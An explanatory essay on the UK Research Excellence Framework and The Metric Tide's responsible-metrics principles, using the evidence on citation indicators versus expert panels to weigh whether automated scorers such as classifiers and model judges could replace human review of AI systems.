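# Responsible metrics in UK research assessment as a precedent for replacing human review of AI systems with automated scoring

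## What is being compared, and why does the question arise?

Responsible metrics is an approach to using numbers to judge research. *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015) proposed the term after a fifteen-month independent review of how British universities and research funders use citation counts, league tables and similar figures. The report preferred to call such a figure an "indicator", meaning a number that people take as a sign of a quality it does not measure directly. For example, a citation count records how often other researchers have referred to an article, and hurried readers take it as a sign that the article is good. The report advised that indicators should support expert judgement, not replace it, and set out five principles of responsible use.

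People who build and check AI systems face a similar choice. They can have a qualified person examine a system's output, or have a program score it. Automated scoring covers any procedure that grades an AI output or an AI system without a person judging each case. How far it may replace experts is an open question, and the 2015 review addressed a closely related one in a field where experts have long done the grading. Because the review concerned research and not AI systems, any lesson for AI is an inference that holds only as far as the two cases are alike.

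### What the REF grades

The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's national assessment of university research. The public funding bodies of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland first ran it in 2014, ran it again in 2021, and will publish the next results in December 2029. REF results influence how about £2 billion of public money is distributed each year.

Under REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), universities submit work in 34 subject fields, called units of assessment (there were 36 in 2014). A sub-panel of experts in each field assesses the submissions. Four main panels oversee the sub-panels, covering medicine, health and life sciences; the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics; the social sciences; and the arts and humanities. According to REF 2029's *Main and sub panels*, each main panel includes the chairs of its sub-panels and further members with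 interdisciplinary or international expertise. It sets the overall criteria, keeps standards consistent and approves the final outcomes. Universities cannot appeal their results.

The panels grade three elements of each submission. The funding bodies have renamed them for 2029 and moved some weight away from publications. The criteria in the table come from REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*.

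| Element (2029 name) | What the panel examines | Criteria in 2014 | Weight in 2014 | Weight in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (Contribution to Knowledge and Understanding) | Articles, books and other products of research | Originality, significance, rigour | 65% | 55% |
| Impact (Engagement and Impact) | Case studies of effects on the wider world | Reach, significance | 20% | 25% |
| Environment (Strategy, People and Research Environment) | Written statements, with data on doctorates and research income | Vitality, sustainability | 15% | 20% |

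The scale runs from unclassified to four stars. Four-star outputs are "world-leading in terms of originality, significance and rigour". Three-star outputs are internationally excellent but fall short of the highest standards, two-star outputs are recognised internationally, and one-star outputs are recognised nationally. Work that falls below that level or does not count as research is unclassified. REF 2021's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* kept the same wording. The four main panels have agreed shared definitions for the coming round, and REF 2029 (2026) describes this as a change of language that does not alter the quality expected at each level.

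None of these definitions contains a number. A panel member deciding between three and four stars has to know the field well enough to compare an article with the best work in it. In expert review, which researchers call peer review, qualified people make this kind of judgement by examining the thing itself.

The REF publishes a quality profile, which gives the percentage of a university's work in a field that reached each level. The profile is a weighted average. Suppose a panel gives four stars to 40% of a department's outputs, 60% of its impact and 50% of its environment. Under the 2029 weights, the overall four-star share is 0.55 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.20 × 50, or 47%. The REF does not publish grades for individual articles. Anyone asking whether a machine could do the panel's work must therefore specify whether it has to be right about each article or only about the total, since errors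 on single articles can cancel out.

### What people assess in AI

AI has no single exercise of this kind, and the word "evaluation" covers at least four different objects.

Sometimes the object being assessed is a single output, such as an answer, a summary or a change to a computer program. The assessor wants to know whether it is correct, useful or harmful. Finding out may take seconds for a sum and weeks for a new proof.

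A developer or an outside tester may instead assess a whole system before release. They want to know how it will behave in situations nobody has yet seen, such as when users make requests the testers did not think of. They can only test a sample of its behaviour and reason from that. After release, the operator can study logs, complaints and incidents from real use. This evidence is more realistic, but there is far more of it than anyone can read.

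The last object is a developer's safety claim, for example that a model gives no meaningful help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. The assessor examines the argument for the claim and judges whether the tests support it. Of everything on the list, this is closest to what a REF panel member does with an article. AI assurance is the general name for the testing, auditing and certifying that gives other people grounds to trust a system, and in some places the law requires parts of it.

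### Four kinds of automated scoring

The simplest automated scorer is a fixed check, such as a program that checks an arithmetic answer against a stored key, or runs code against tests and counts the passes. The same output always gets the same score, provided the tests behave consistently.

A trained classifier learns its rule from examples. People label several thousand chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, a training procedure fits a model to the labels, and the model assigns each new reply a probability of being harmful. Someone also has to choose the probability above which a reply counts as harmful.

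A model judge is a language model instructed to grade or compare the outputs of AI systems. An evaluator might give the judge a medical question, two systems' answers and a page of marking criteria, and ask which answer is better. A large part of the appeal is that the evaluator can change the criteria by rewriting the page, without retraining the model.

In an automated audit, an AI agent probes another AI system over many interactions. The person in charge might specify a concern, such as whether an accounting assistant would help a manager hide losses. The agent writes scenarios, generates the manager's messages turn by turn, tries another approach when one fails, and then scores or reports what it found. Such an audit usually includes a model judge and shares its weaknesses. It can also miss a fault if it never creates the situation in which the fault appears.

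All of these still depend on human judgement, because somebody wrote the answer key, labelled the replies, drafted the marking criteria or chose the concern. Automation means that people make this judgement earlier, deciding how to treat a whole class of cases without seeing most of them. A citation count is different because it records how often other researchers later cited an article and uses none of the article's content.

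### Supplement, triage, replace

A score can supplement an expert's judgement, as the REF already allows in some subjects. Roberts (2026) reports in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* that the two science panels will use citation data, each in its own way, as will only one sub-panel in the social sciences and none in the arts and humanities. The panel member sees the figure, reads the article and gives the grade. Similarly, a reviewer advising on the release of an AI system might look at a model judge's average marks and then read a few hundred transcripts before forming a view.

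In triage, the score determines which cases the expert sees. A university with more articles than it can submit could use a program to rank them all, then ask its professors to read only those near the borderline. An AI developer could run an automated audit over 10,000 conversations and pass the 200 most worrying to a specialist.

A score replaces expert judgment when it alone determines the decision. A funding body would do this if it calculated each department's grant from citation counts and dissolved its expert panels. A developer does it when it releases a model automatically because a classifier found harmful replies in fewer than, say, one in a thousand tests, and nobody reads the replies.

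Much disagreement comes from confusing these roles. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), whom the funding bodies asked to study AI predictions of article grades, advised against using the predictions to help with scoring decisions yet. They recommended pilot tests, which should include using the predictions "alongside, or instead of, bibliometric data". Under that proposal, the predictions could replace citation data and the panel would go on grading, though a reader who skims might take "instead of" as a plan to remove the reviewers.

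These arrangements are also harder to tell apart than their names suggest. In the audit above, the specialist judges 200 conversations and the score alone in effect determines the result for the other 9,800, so triage is replacement for every case that nobody opens. Supplementing can also turn into replacement, because a reviewer with four minutes per case and a score already on the screen may end up copying it, even if the procedure gives the reviewer the decision. Classifying an arrangement therefore requires knowing what the experts read and how often they depart from the score.

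### Why replacement is attractive

In REF 2021, panels assessed 185,594 research outputs and some 7,000 impact case studies, according to the education website EdCentral. At one hour per output, a single reader would need about 110 years of full-time work to read the outputs alone. The University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector assess* puts the total cost of the round at around £471 million, an average of £3 million per participating institution, and forecasts a much higher cost for the next. The £471 million is about 3% of eight years of funding at £2 billion a year. That may be a fair price for allocating so much money, but it is conspicuous when universities are short of funds. Automating the panels' reading would not save the full amount, because universities also spend staff time choosing, checking and writing up what they submit.

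The same study, led by Richard Watermeyer and funded by Research England, found that some universities already use generative AI to review and score their own research. Support staff were much keener on the tools than academics were, and staff at newer universities, which have considerably less to spend on preparing for the REF, were much keener than those at older ones. Poorer institutions want cheap scoring partly to keep up with richer ones.

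Wilsdon and colleagues warned in *The Metric Tide* that adding indicators increases the total burden unless peer review shrinks at the same time. A supplementary score is one more thing to collect, check and discuss. Of the three roles, only triage and replacement save money, because they reduce how much experts read. An institution that adopts scores to cut costs therefore has a reason to keep moving them towards replacement, even if it first promised that they would only inform expert review.

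Volume is an even greater problem in AI evaluation. In a modest hypothetical test plan, an evaluator writes 1,000 situations, runs each ten times because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and repeats the whole set for five successive versions of the system. That produces 50,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one reader would need more than 8,000 hours, or about five working years, to read them. The plan does not cover the system's use after release or long tasks whose records run to hundreds of pages.

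AI developers also need assessments faster than universities do. An article published in January 2021 can go into the 2029 exercise and will first affect funding in the academic year 2030–31. Universities have learned to live with that delay. An AI developer that waited even a few months for expert grades might already have replaced the model by the time they arrived, and some decisions, such as whether to block a reply before the user sees it, leave no time for human review.

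The remaining attraction of automated scoring is consistency. Experts tire and differ from one another, and whole disciplines differ in what they reward, which is one reason the REF's main panels have worked to agree on common language. A program applies the same criteria to every case. It also repeats any mistake in those criteria every time, whereas a group of human readers would probably make a variety of mistakes.

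The official position in research assessment is cautious for now. Roberts reports that the final rules for 2029 confine AI to internal administration and leave judgements of quality to people. In December 2026, discussing the round after 2029, Catriona Firth of Research England, which manages the REF, called the exercise "not the place to experiment" with AI tools because of the money involved (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026). Firth added that the funders would not introduce anything radically different before testing it.

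### What a precedent can offer

One thing AI evaluators might take from research assessment is the rule that indicators should support experts, not supplant them, which they would then apply to automated scores. Borrowing this rule is justified only if the reasons behind it also hold for AI evaluation, and some of the reasons in *The Metric Tide* concern peculiarities of citation data, such as poor coverage of the arts and humanities.

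The British method of deciding is easier to borrow than the British conclusion. Before giving their advice, Wilsdon and colleagues commissioned a comparison between a range of indicators and the grades that REF panels had given to the same outputs, and looked at how the results varied by field and year of publication. A laboratory could run a similar comparison on a model judge, find that it performed well on some tasks, and let it replace people there, which would follow the British procedure but depart from its conclusion.

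The precedent may also serve simply as a warning. Wilsdon and colleagues noted that people can game journal impact factors and citation counts, and that badly chosen indicators create perverse incentives. This warning applies even if the two fields are much less alike. It requires only that a developer's release, revenue or reputation depends on a score, and that the developer can raise the score without improving the system.

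## What did The Metric Tide conclude, and does it ever allow replacement?

Before the first REF, the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) ran a pilot in 2008 and 2009 to test several ways of using citation data to grade research. The Metric Tide reports that the data were not robust enough to be used in a formula or as the main indicator of quality, although they might help expert reviewers. In April 2014, David Willetts, the minister for universities and science, reopened the question by announcing an independent review, chaired by James Wilsdon of the University of Sussex.

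Wilsdon's steering group had no obvious reason to oppose metrics. Its members included HEFCE's head of research policy, the head of evaluation at the Wellcome Trust (a large medical research charity) and two specialists in measuring research, Paul Wouters and Mike Thelwall. Thelwall later led the funding bodies' study of AI predictions. The group received 153 written responses, including 67 from universities, 42 from individuals and 27 from learned societies. It also held six workshops, commissioned a literature review, ran focus groups with people who had just served on REF 2014 panels, and had HEFCE compare 15 indicators with the panels' grades. Most of those who gave evidence were sceptical about a larger role for indicators, but a significant minority supported one if the indicators were designed carefully and the data improved.

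### The five principles

Two well-known statements on the subject already existed. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) aims to stop institutions from judging individual researchers by journal-based figures such as the impact factor, the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles. The Leiden Manifesto contains ten principles for better research metrics. According to the University of Manchester's *What are responsible metrics?*, these include adjusting figures for differences between fields and keeping evaluations open to verification.

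Wilsdon and colleagues drew on both, and on a wider movement for "responsible research and innovation", when they defined responsible metrics by five principles:

- Robustness means "basing metrics on the best possible data in terms of accuracy and scope".
- Humility means "recognising that quantitative evaluation should support – but not supplant – qualitative, expert assessment".
- Transparency means keeping the collection and analysis of data open, so that the people under evaluation can "test and verify the results".
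- Diversity means "accounting for variation by field" and using a range of indicators, so that the system supports many kinds of research and many kinds of research career.
- Reflexivity means "recognising and anticipating the systemic and potential effects of indicators", and updating the indicators in response.

Robustness, transparency, diversity and reflexivity concern how well an indicator is made. Its data can be better or worse, for example, and its owner can publish more or less of the method. Humility concerns what the indicator is for, and allows a score only to supplement expert judgment, however good the data. The Metric Tide's verdicts on the REF are more conditional than this list, which seems to rule out replacement permanently when read alone.

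### Outputs, impact and environment

The group reached a separate verdict on each of the three elements that REF panels grade. For outputs, it found that grading by indicators alone was "not currently feasible". Citation databases covered much of the arts and humanities poorly and handled other kinds of output less well than journal articles. Architects may submit buildings and design projects, which participants in one workshop said do not fit into metrics at all. Participants from psychosocial studies described provocative papers that collect many citations even though colleagues know they are poor. There were also worries about gender bias in whom researchers cite. The group recommended that panels continue to use citation data, but only to inform their own judgement.

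The Metric Tide was firmer about impact, which universities describe in case studies. The available numbers each fit only one kind of effect. Patent counts, for example, may indicate commercial use but can't show that research changed a government policy. The group was more worried that if such numbers decided the grade, universities competing for money would choose stories that fit the indicators, and "impact" would gradually come to mean whatever could be counted. Australia already measured wider impact by patents, plant breeders' rights, registered designs and commercial income, and the group heard concerns there about this narrowing. Preparing the case studies for 2014 cost universities an estimated £55 million, but the group preferred to keep them and issue guidance on the figures they should contain.

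The Metric Tide did, however, recommend more use of numbers in assessing research environment, with enough context to interpret them. This was the only part of the REF for which the review group found "general enthusiasm for a strongly quantitative approach", mainly among panel members. They had read long narrative statements and found it hard to tell a good research environment from good writing about one. They also had figures on doctorates and research income, but these covered a whole department, including staff whose work the university had not submitted, and came without the department's size. Panel members therefore couldn't tell from the figures whether an income of £10 million was for 20 researchers or 200.

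Panel members most wanted numbers for the elements where their own expertise gave them least to go on. They can read an article themselves, and its citation count is only indirect evidence of its quality. An environment statement is a university's description of itself, so a count of completed doctorates may well be better evidence. Whether a number deserves more weight seems to depend partly on how directly the expert can examine what is being assessed.

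### Informed peer review

The Metric Tide favoured "informed peer review", in which experts consult selected indicators but make the judgement themselves. REF 2014 had already tried it. Sub-panels could ask for citation data, and 11 of the 36 did, mostly in the life and physical sciences. Economics was the only social science among them.

The REF team took each article's citation count from Scopus, a commercial database, and added typical citation rates for the field and year so that panel members could tell whether a count was high. Under the instructions, expert review remained the primary means of assessment, and panels had to treat outputs without citation data no differently from those with it. They also had to allow for the low counts of recent articles, for differences between fields, and for the possibility that researchers cited a work to attack it. They could not use journal impact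 factors. The computer scientists had also wanted counts from Google Scholar, which covers more of their conference papers, but the REF team could not agree a way of obtaining them in bulk.

In practice, the citation data mainly affected borderline judgements. At least two panel members generally read each output and discussed it if their scores differed. The main panel for medicine and the life sciences reported that its sub-panels used citations only where these were "a positive indicator of academic uptake", typically when the readers disagreed. The economists said the data had informed marginal judgements and changed few scores. Members of panels that used citations generally thought them helpful, while members of other panels were more critical.

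This is a mild use of citation data, but it can still affect grades. If a panel consults citations only when they are favourable, they can raise a grade but never lower it, so widely cited fields and authors gain slightly on average. Informed peer review kept indicators in a supplementary role in 2014, but when two experts disagreed, an indicator could still decide the grade for that output, even if it had almost no effect on the results as a whole.

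### Reasons that can expire and reasons that may not

*The Metric Tide* makes two arguments against replacing the panels. They often appear in the same paragraph, but they have different consequences for anyone applying the review to another time or technology.

One of them is empirical. The group found that the indicators available in 2015 missed whole subjects, matched the panels' grades only weakly in most fields, and worked worst for new publications. *The Metric Tide* said that grading outputs by numbers was "not currently feasible" and that coverage of the arts and humanities was limited "at this time". Chemistry World's *Review calls for responsible use of metrics in UK research* carried a similar comment, that there was no sensible prospect "in the near future" of a REF run on metrics. The group also wanted these obstacles removed. Six of its twenty recommendations concern better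 data, for instance by giving every researcher and every output a unique identifier so that databases stop confusing them. It would be odd to ask for this work if better data could not change the conclusion.

The Metric Tide also makes an argument from principle. Even if someone solved the problems of coverage and bias, Wilsdon and colleagues wrote, "no set of numbers, however broad" was likely to capture the panels' nuanced judgements. The word "likely" makes this a prediction about what numbers can do, which could, at least in theory, be wrong.

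The Metric Tide also gives reasons for its prediction, some of which apply more widely than others. One is that citation counts ignore a work's content. They cannot be used to assess a grant proposal or an unpublished manuscript, because nobody has had the chance to cite it. This is a decisive objection to citation counts, but it does not apply to a scorer that processes the text itself.

A more general reason is that designing a measure of excellence also fixes a definition of excellence. Research changes and new fields appear between old ones, but a formula written for the old fields will keep rewarding what researchers in those fields valued. This applies to any scoring rule, including a page of marking criteria for a model judge. Panels also have written criteria, but a criterion like "originality" leaves a reader free to recognise a kind of originality that nobody foresaw. The principle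 of reflexivity partly addresses this problem by requiring people to update their indicators. The problem therefore supports regular revision at least as strongly as it supports a ban.

Chapter 9 gives a further reason in one sentence about correlation, the degree to which two sets of scores rise and fall together. A strong correlation between indicators and panel grades is "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for replacing the panels, because national assessment does more than distribute money. If a formula reproduced every department's results exactly, funders could allocate the same grants without panels, and universities could still compare themselves with one another. But the REF is also meant to provide public accountability for research spending and to help departments improve. A department that scored badly would learn that its articles had few citations, which is a poor guide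 to what was wrong with the research. Preparing for the REF also changes what universities do, and a formula that matched the old grades might encourage quite different behaviour.

Calling agreement with the experts "necessary", even if "not sufficient", rules out any indicator that fails to match them, whatever its other merits. If the experts are wrong, a better indicator would disagree with them and be excluded. The group knew that panels make mistakes, so the condition assumes that their grades are at least good enough to serve as a standard.

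### The faults of peer review

The group did not pretend that this standard was a high one. Its own list of the weaknesses of peer review is long:

- It is slow and expensive, although most of the cost stays hidden in academics' working time.
- It is subjective, opaque and inconsistent, so that two reviewers often disagree about the same work.
- Reviewers show bias, for example by gender in career decisions, and in favour of prestigious institutions and dominant schools of thought. Already famous researchers also tend to attract further credit, which strengthens the bias.
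- Reviewers can abuse the process to block a rival or steal an idea.
- They are not very good at finding errors in data, or even fraud.
- They cannot read everything a country produces, so rankings depend on which works universities choose to submit.
- New and interdisciplinary fields may not have enough qualified reviewers.

The group also credited reviewers with specialised knowledge, an ability to assess things like novelty that are hard to quantify, and an understanding of the setting in which the research took place. It listed subjectivity as both a weakness and a strength. One respondent, the University of Southampton, thought metrics could be fairer because anyone can check how a score came about. Many other respondents called peer review the gold standard.

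The Metric Tide quotes Derek Sayer, a critic of the way the REF conducts peer review, who warned against comparing "a crude caricature of metrics with an idealized chimera of peer review". It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and compare a carefully designed indicator with a panel of tired and prejudiced professors. A fair comparison would assess both as they actually operate, on the same material. The Metric Tide made only part of this comparison. It placed a detailed critique of peer review outside its scope, and its statistical work compared indicators with panel grades without measuring how often a second panel would have given the same grades.

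The Metric Tide defended peer review as the "least worst" form of academic governance, and suggested that it had kept its place arguably because nobody had a workable alternative. The same reasoning would count in favour of a new method that had fewer of peer review's faults.

### Costs, and three options for later rounds

Many supporters of indicators wanted them to save money, and the group thought these supporters were treating indicators as almost free. Experience in 2014 suggested they were not. Universities spent considerable effort checking and correcting the citation data and official statistics that the REF used. Once they knew that some panels would look at citations, they began using citations to decide what to submit, which added further work. Much of the expense came from selecting staff and outputs, a task that would remain even if a formula did the grading. This experience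 led the group to warn that indicators add to the burden unless reviewing shrinks.

The same passage contains the clearest permission to reduce expert review. The group thought it likely that, as data improve and indicators become "more robust and trusted by the community", savings from "the reduction of peer review effort in some areas" could outweigh the cost of collecting them. The conditions are therefore better data, more robust indicators, and acceptance by the researchers being assessed. Even an accurate indicator could fail the third condition. The permission also covers only some areas. The group did not say which, but its findings by subject point towards fields such as clinical medicine, chemistry and physics, where the indicators matched the panels relatively well.

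The group then considered three designs for the next REF. It recommended keeping the panels and gradually giving them more data. A second design would have removed the panels and graded everything by a set of metrics. Australia and Italy did something like this for the natural sciences, but neither linked the results directly to funding. The group rejected the metrics-only design as not "sufficiently robust, defensible or desirable". Whether a design is desirable is a value judgement, so better data alone could not reverse that part of the group's verdict.

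Under the third design, which lay between the other two, funders would calculate indicators every year and convene full panels only about once a decade. Indicators alone would determine any adjustment in the years between, so they would replace expert review most of the time. The group did not recommend this design because an apparent change in a department's quality might come from the switch of method. For example, if a panel rated 40% of a department's work four-star and the indicators put the figure at 46% a year later, nobody could tell whether the research had improved. Funders could partly solve this problem by also calculating the indicators in the panel year and comparing later results with those, but they would still need evidence that changes in the indicators followed changes in quality.

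A variant was to assess only a representative sample of outputs. If experts read the sample, this would save money without using metrics to judge the outputs, so the objections about citation coverage would not apply.

The group turned down these intermediate designs for the next round, but wrote that adding data step by step would leave "more radical options" open in the longer term, and named this third design as an example. This is hard to reconcile with humility as a permanent rule. The group probably meant humility to describe the right relation between scores and experts on the evidence of 2015, and expected to look at the evidence again. It never suggested that the panels might disappear altogether.

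### The 2022 follow-up

Seven years later, the funding bodies wanted to know whether developments since 2015 would "negate or change" any of *The Metric Tide*'s conclusions, according to *Reviewing the role of metrics in research assessment* by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding agency. Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon (2022) responded with *Harnessing the Metric Tide*, a much shorter review with ten recommendations. Wilsdon and Stephen Curry had both worked on the original, so they were partly reviewing their own advice.

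The report upheld the central conclusion that the funders should avoid an all-metric REF, which it considered "unlikely" to deliver what researchers, government and others needed from the exercise, as Times Higher Education reported. No available indicator was nearly as rich as the impact case studies. The report accepted that better methods of analysis might offer more opportunities to use metrics, but it also observed that universities rarely abandon citation analysis over its flaws, even where doing so would be more rigorous.

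The biggest change was in the kind of data Curry and colleagues wanted. They proposed "data for good", such as pay gaps by gender and ethnicity, the share of research staff on short-term contracts, and the amount of research leave taken. These figures would inform the environment element, which the team thought should count for more than 15% of the result. They describe how an institution treats its researchers and would not replace anyone's opinion of an article. Curry and colleagues also wanted funders to "evaluate with the evaluated", meaning that the researchers under assessment should help design the indicators and interpret the results.

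Two further proposals bear more directly on replacement. The authors asked the funders to simplify the purposes of the REF. If the exercise existed only to distribute money, the objection that a close match is "not sufficient" would be much weaker, because it depends on the REF having other purposes. They also suggested grading whole institutions or broad groups of subjects instead of departments. In Research Professional News, they explained that this would allow the use of aggregated data, which "may provide a more reliable indication" of some aspects of quality. They still favoured a mixture of methods, but assessing larger units could make existing metrics more useful.

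By 2015 only three British universities had signed DORA. One of them, Manchester, had a strategic plan whose first performance indicator was a place in the top 25 of the Shanghai world ranking. Signing DORA did not oblige a university to ignore rankings, but the example shows that a signature is weak evidence of whether a university manages by numbers.

The funders and universities set up the UK Forum for Responsible Research Metrics in 2016, as the review had recommended. The forum surveyed research organisations in the winter of 2017. Times Higher Education reported that, of the 96 that responded, 78% had no policy on research metrics and 78% had not signed DORA. Nearly a third were not considering signing it. In *UK Progress towards the use of metrics responsibly* (2018), the forum counted 26 British signatories by July 2018, nine more than in February. It found that universities agreed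 with the principles but had done little to put them into practice, often because they did not know how.

By 2022 Gadd, Wilsdon and Curry saw visible progress on almost all of The Metric Tide's recommendations, though some institutions had yet to act credibly on their statements. Part of the difficulty was outside the universities' control. The three described discussions with university leaders who wanted to rely less on citations in their own evaluations, but asked how they could while the companies that produce the global rankings still judged them by citations.

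## How closely did indicators match the expert panels, and was that the right test?

Most of the empirical case against replacing the panels came from one analysis. In 2015, HEFCE's analysts compared the unpublished grades for individual outputs with 15 indicators for Wilsdon and colleagues. Earlier researchers had only departmental averages. Nobody can now repeat the comparison. *Peer review and citation data in predicting university rankings, a large-scale analysis* (Pride and Knoth, 2018) reports that HEFCE said it had destroyed the grades to forestall requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

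### The 2015 comparison

The analysts began with 191,150 outputs in 36 units of assessment and could use 149,670 of them, or 78%. Each usable output needed a digital object identifier, the permanent code that publishers attach to most journal articles, and a record at Elsevier, the publisher that supplied the indicators. The indicators included raw and field-corrected citation counts, measures of a journal's standing, and the numbers of authors, downloads and tweets.

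Coverage ranged from nearly 100% in Chemistry and 99% in Clinical Medicine to 41% in Law, 28% in English and 17% in Classics. Classicists write many books. Only a quarter of their outputs were journal articles, and even among those, a third had no identifier. A citation formula would have graded Classics on about one output in six. A funder also could not assume that the missing work resembled the rest, because the analysts found that even in well-covered fields, outputs without indicator data had a different chance of four stars from outputs with it.

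The analysts calculated rank correlations for the outputs they could use. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of outputs by an indicator matches their order by grade, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The highest overall correlation was 0.340, for SCImago Journal Rank, which measures a journal's standing and gives more weight to citations from important journals. Plain citation counts reached 0.246 and tweets 0.090.

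The indicator that most closely matched the panels' judgements was a measure of the journal, even though the REF's rules required panels to ignore journal impact factors. Good journals may choose good articles, and panel members may also have rated articles more highly because of where they appeared. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Correlations were much weaker for newer outputs. The correlation for citation counts was 0.382 among outputs published in 2008 and 0.154 among those from 2013, which had had hardly any time to be cited. Lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlation for journal rank fell almost as far, from 0.372 to 0.177, and a journal's standing does not depend on when one of its articles came out. The analysts based their detailed results on 2008 alone and warned that these correlations were probably the highest obtainable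 from the data.

Within that year, the results varied widely between fields. Citation counts correlated with grades at 0.676 in Clinical Medicine and about 0.61 in Chemistry and Physics, but at roughly zero in English and the performing arts. In Economics, journal rank correlated with grades at 0.751, though on only 265 outputs. HEFCE's analysts concluded that single indicators could not provide a like-for-like replacement for peer review. They also wrote that, because the results varied so much, any decision about replacement "would need to be made on a case-by-case basis". People who cite the study seldom mention this second conclusion.

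Even where the correlation was strong, a high citation count did not guarantee a high grade. Unclassified outputs from 2008 had 40.8 citations on average, compared with 26.8 for three-star outputs. The panels left some work unclassified for reasons unrelated to its quality and not reflected in citation counts, for instance because the person submitting it had not really contributed to it. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (2022) repeated the check with grades from REF 2021. No field had all of its 25 most cited articles graded four stars, although seven fields came close.

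The analysts also asked whether people with equal indicator scores received equal grades. In four units, covering psychology, computer science, architecture and economics, women were less likely than men to get four stars for outputs with the same scores. Early-career researchers did worse in economics and social work. Some people who gave evidence to the review worried that researchers cite women less than they deserve. If that is right, a woman's article with 40 citations should on average be better than a man's with 40, and panels should have graded it higher. The panels may have been biased, or the articles may have differed in ways that none of the indicators captured. Either way, an indicator that reproduced the grades perfectly would also have reproduced this gap.

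### What 76% accuracy hides

HEFCE's analysts tried using each indicator to predict which outputs had received four stars. For citation counts in 2008, they set the cut-off at 41 citations because about as many outputs reached that number as had received four stars.

| 2008 outputs | Panel gave four stars | Panel gave fewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 citations or more | 2,495 | 2,435 | 4,930 |
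| Fewer than 41 | 2,545 | 13,585 | 16,130 |
| Total | 5,040 | 16,020 | 21,060 |

The analysts reported the rule's precision and sensitivity from this table. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that had four stars, was 50.6% (2,495 out of 4,930). Sensitivity, the share of four-star outputs that the rule flagged, was 49.5% (2,495 out of 5,040).

Accuracy makes the rule look better than it is, because most outputs did not receive four stars. The rule agreed with the panel on 16,080 of 21,060 outputs, or 76.4% (2,495 that received four stars and 13,585 that did not). A rule that never awarded four stars would have agreed with the panel on 16,020 outputs, or 76.1%, so using citations classified only 60 more outputs correctly.

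Accuracy misleads here because four-star work is fairly rare, so most of the agreement comes from saying no. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, removes the part that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters graded independently. The citation rule gave four stars to 23.4% of outputs and the panels gave four stars to 23.9%. If these grades were independent, both would award four stars to 5.6% of outputs and both would give a lower grade to 58.3%, for a total agreement of 63.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.764 − 0.639) / (1 − 0.639), or about 0.35, which means the rule achieved roughly a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. The rule that never awards four stars has a kappa of zero.

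*Do they agree?* (Baccini and De Nicolao, 2016) compared five published guides to interpreting kappa. A value of 0.35 would be "fair" under two of them, "poor" under one and "unacceptable" under two. These labels are conventions, and none of them depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Automated scorers of AI systems have the same problem when the fault they are meant to detect is rare. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, a classifier that passes every reply is 99% accurate. Any report of a scorer's accuracy should therefore also give the accuracy, on the same cases, of a rule that always returns the most common verdict.

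### Departments instead of papers

All of these figures concern single outputs. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, accepted that citations are too weak to judge one publication, but argued that the REF does not need them to, because it exists to assess the research of institutions. They thought the relevant comparison was between the result a panel gives a department and the result citations would give it.

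The two comparisons can give very different results because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the total. In the table above, the citation rule was wrong about 4,980 outputs, yet it awarded only 110 fewer four-star grades than the panels did, a difference of 2%.

This match is weak evidence that the rule works, since HEFCE's analysts chose the cut-off to produce it. Mistakes also need to cancel within each field and each department, and in 2008 they clearly did not. The precision and sensitivity figures for each unit imply that the 41-citation rule would have given Clinical Medicine almost twice as many four-star outputs as its panel did, and Mathematical Sciences fewer than half as many. This is because medical researchers cite one another more than mathematicians do.

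Traag and Waltman corrected for this. They sorted publications into about 4,000 narrow fields and calculated the share of each department's publications that were among the most cited 10% for their field and year. They then multiplied that share by a separate conversion factor for each unit of assessment to predict the department's share of four-star outputs. For example, the physics panel awarded 1,363 four-star grades, and 2,769 of the physics publications were in the top 10%, so the factor for physics was 0.49. A physics department with 40% of its publications in the top 10% would get a predicted four-star share of about 20%.

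The exchange rate between highly cited publications and four-star grades comes from the panel's grades. A funder that abolished the panels would have to keep using an old rate or set a new one itself. Rates also differed a lot between subjects. In Economics, a highly cited publication was worth 1.67 four-star grades.

Agreement was much higher at the department level. The correlation between the predicted and actual four-star shares was above 0.8 in Economics, Clinical Medicine, Physics, Chemistry and Public Health. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reports a similar difference for music departments, whose 2001 grades correlated at 0.81 with their average citation counts but at only 0.46 with individual citation counts. But for the combined unit of music, drama, dance and performing arts in 2014, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of only 0.33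 between departments.

The choice of indicator can matter as much as the level. Pride and Knoth compared departments' average REF grades with their citations, using a different database. In Biological Sciences the correlation was 0.80 with each department's median citation count but 0.19 with the mean, possibly because a few extremely cited papers distort a mean. In mechanical and aeronautical engineering they found a correlation of 0.76, whereas Traag and Waltman had found 0.39. An analyst who tried several indicators and published only the best result would make citations look more reliable than they are. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the indicator before they see the grades.

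### Why totals agree too easily

Some of the strongest correlations in this literature arise because they compare totals, which rise with department size. Suppose a small department submits 20 outputs, of which half are four-star and a tenth are highly cited. A large one submits 400, of which a tenth are four-star and half are highly cited. The two percentages rank the departments in opposite orders. But in totals, the small department has 10 four-star outputs and 2 highly cited ones, while the large department has 40 and 200, so the large department ranks first on both measures.

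Traag and Waltman showed the effect by giving 1,000 imaginary institutions two unrelated random scores. When they multiplied both scores by each institution's size, the correlation could be as high as 0.7 or 0.8. Size inflates the correlation in the real data too. In Mathematical Sciences it was 0.96 for totals and 0.39 for proportions. Totals do matter for funding, because bigger departments get more money, but department size can be measured without citations.

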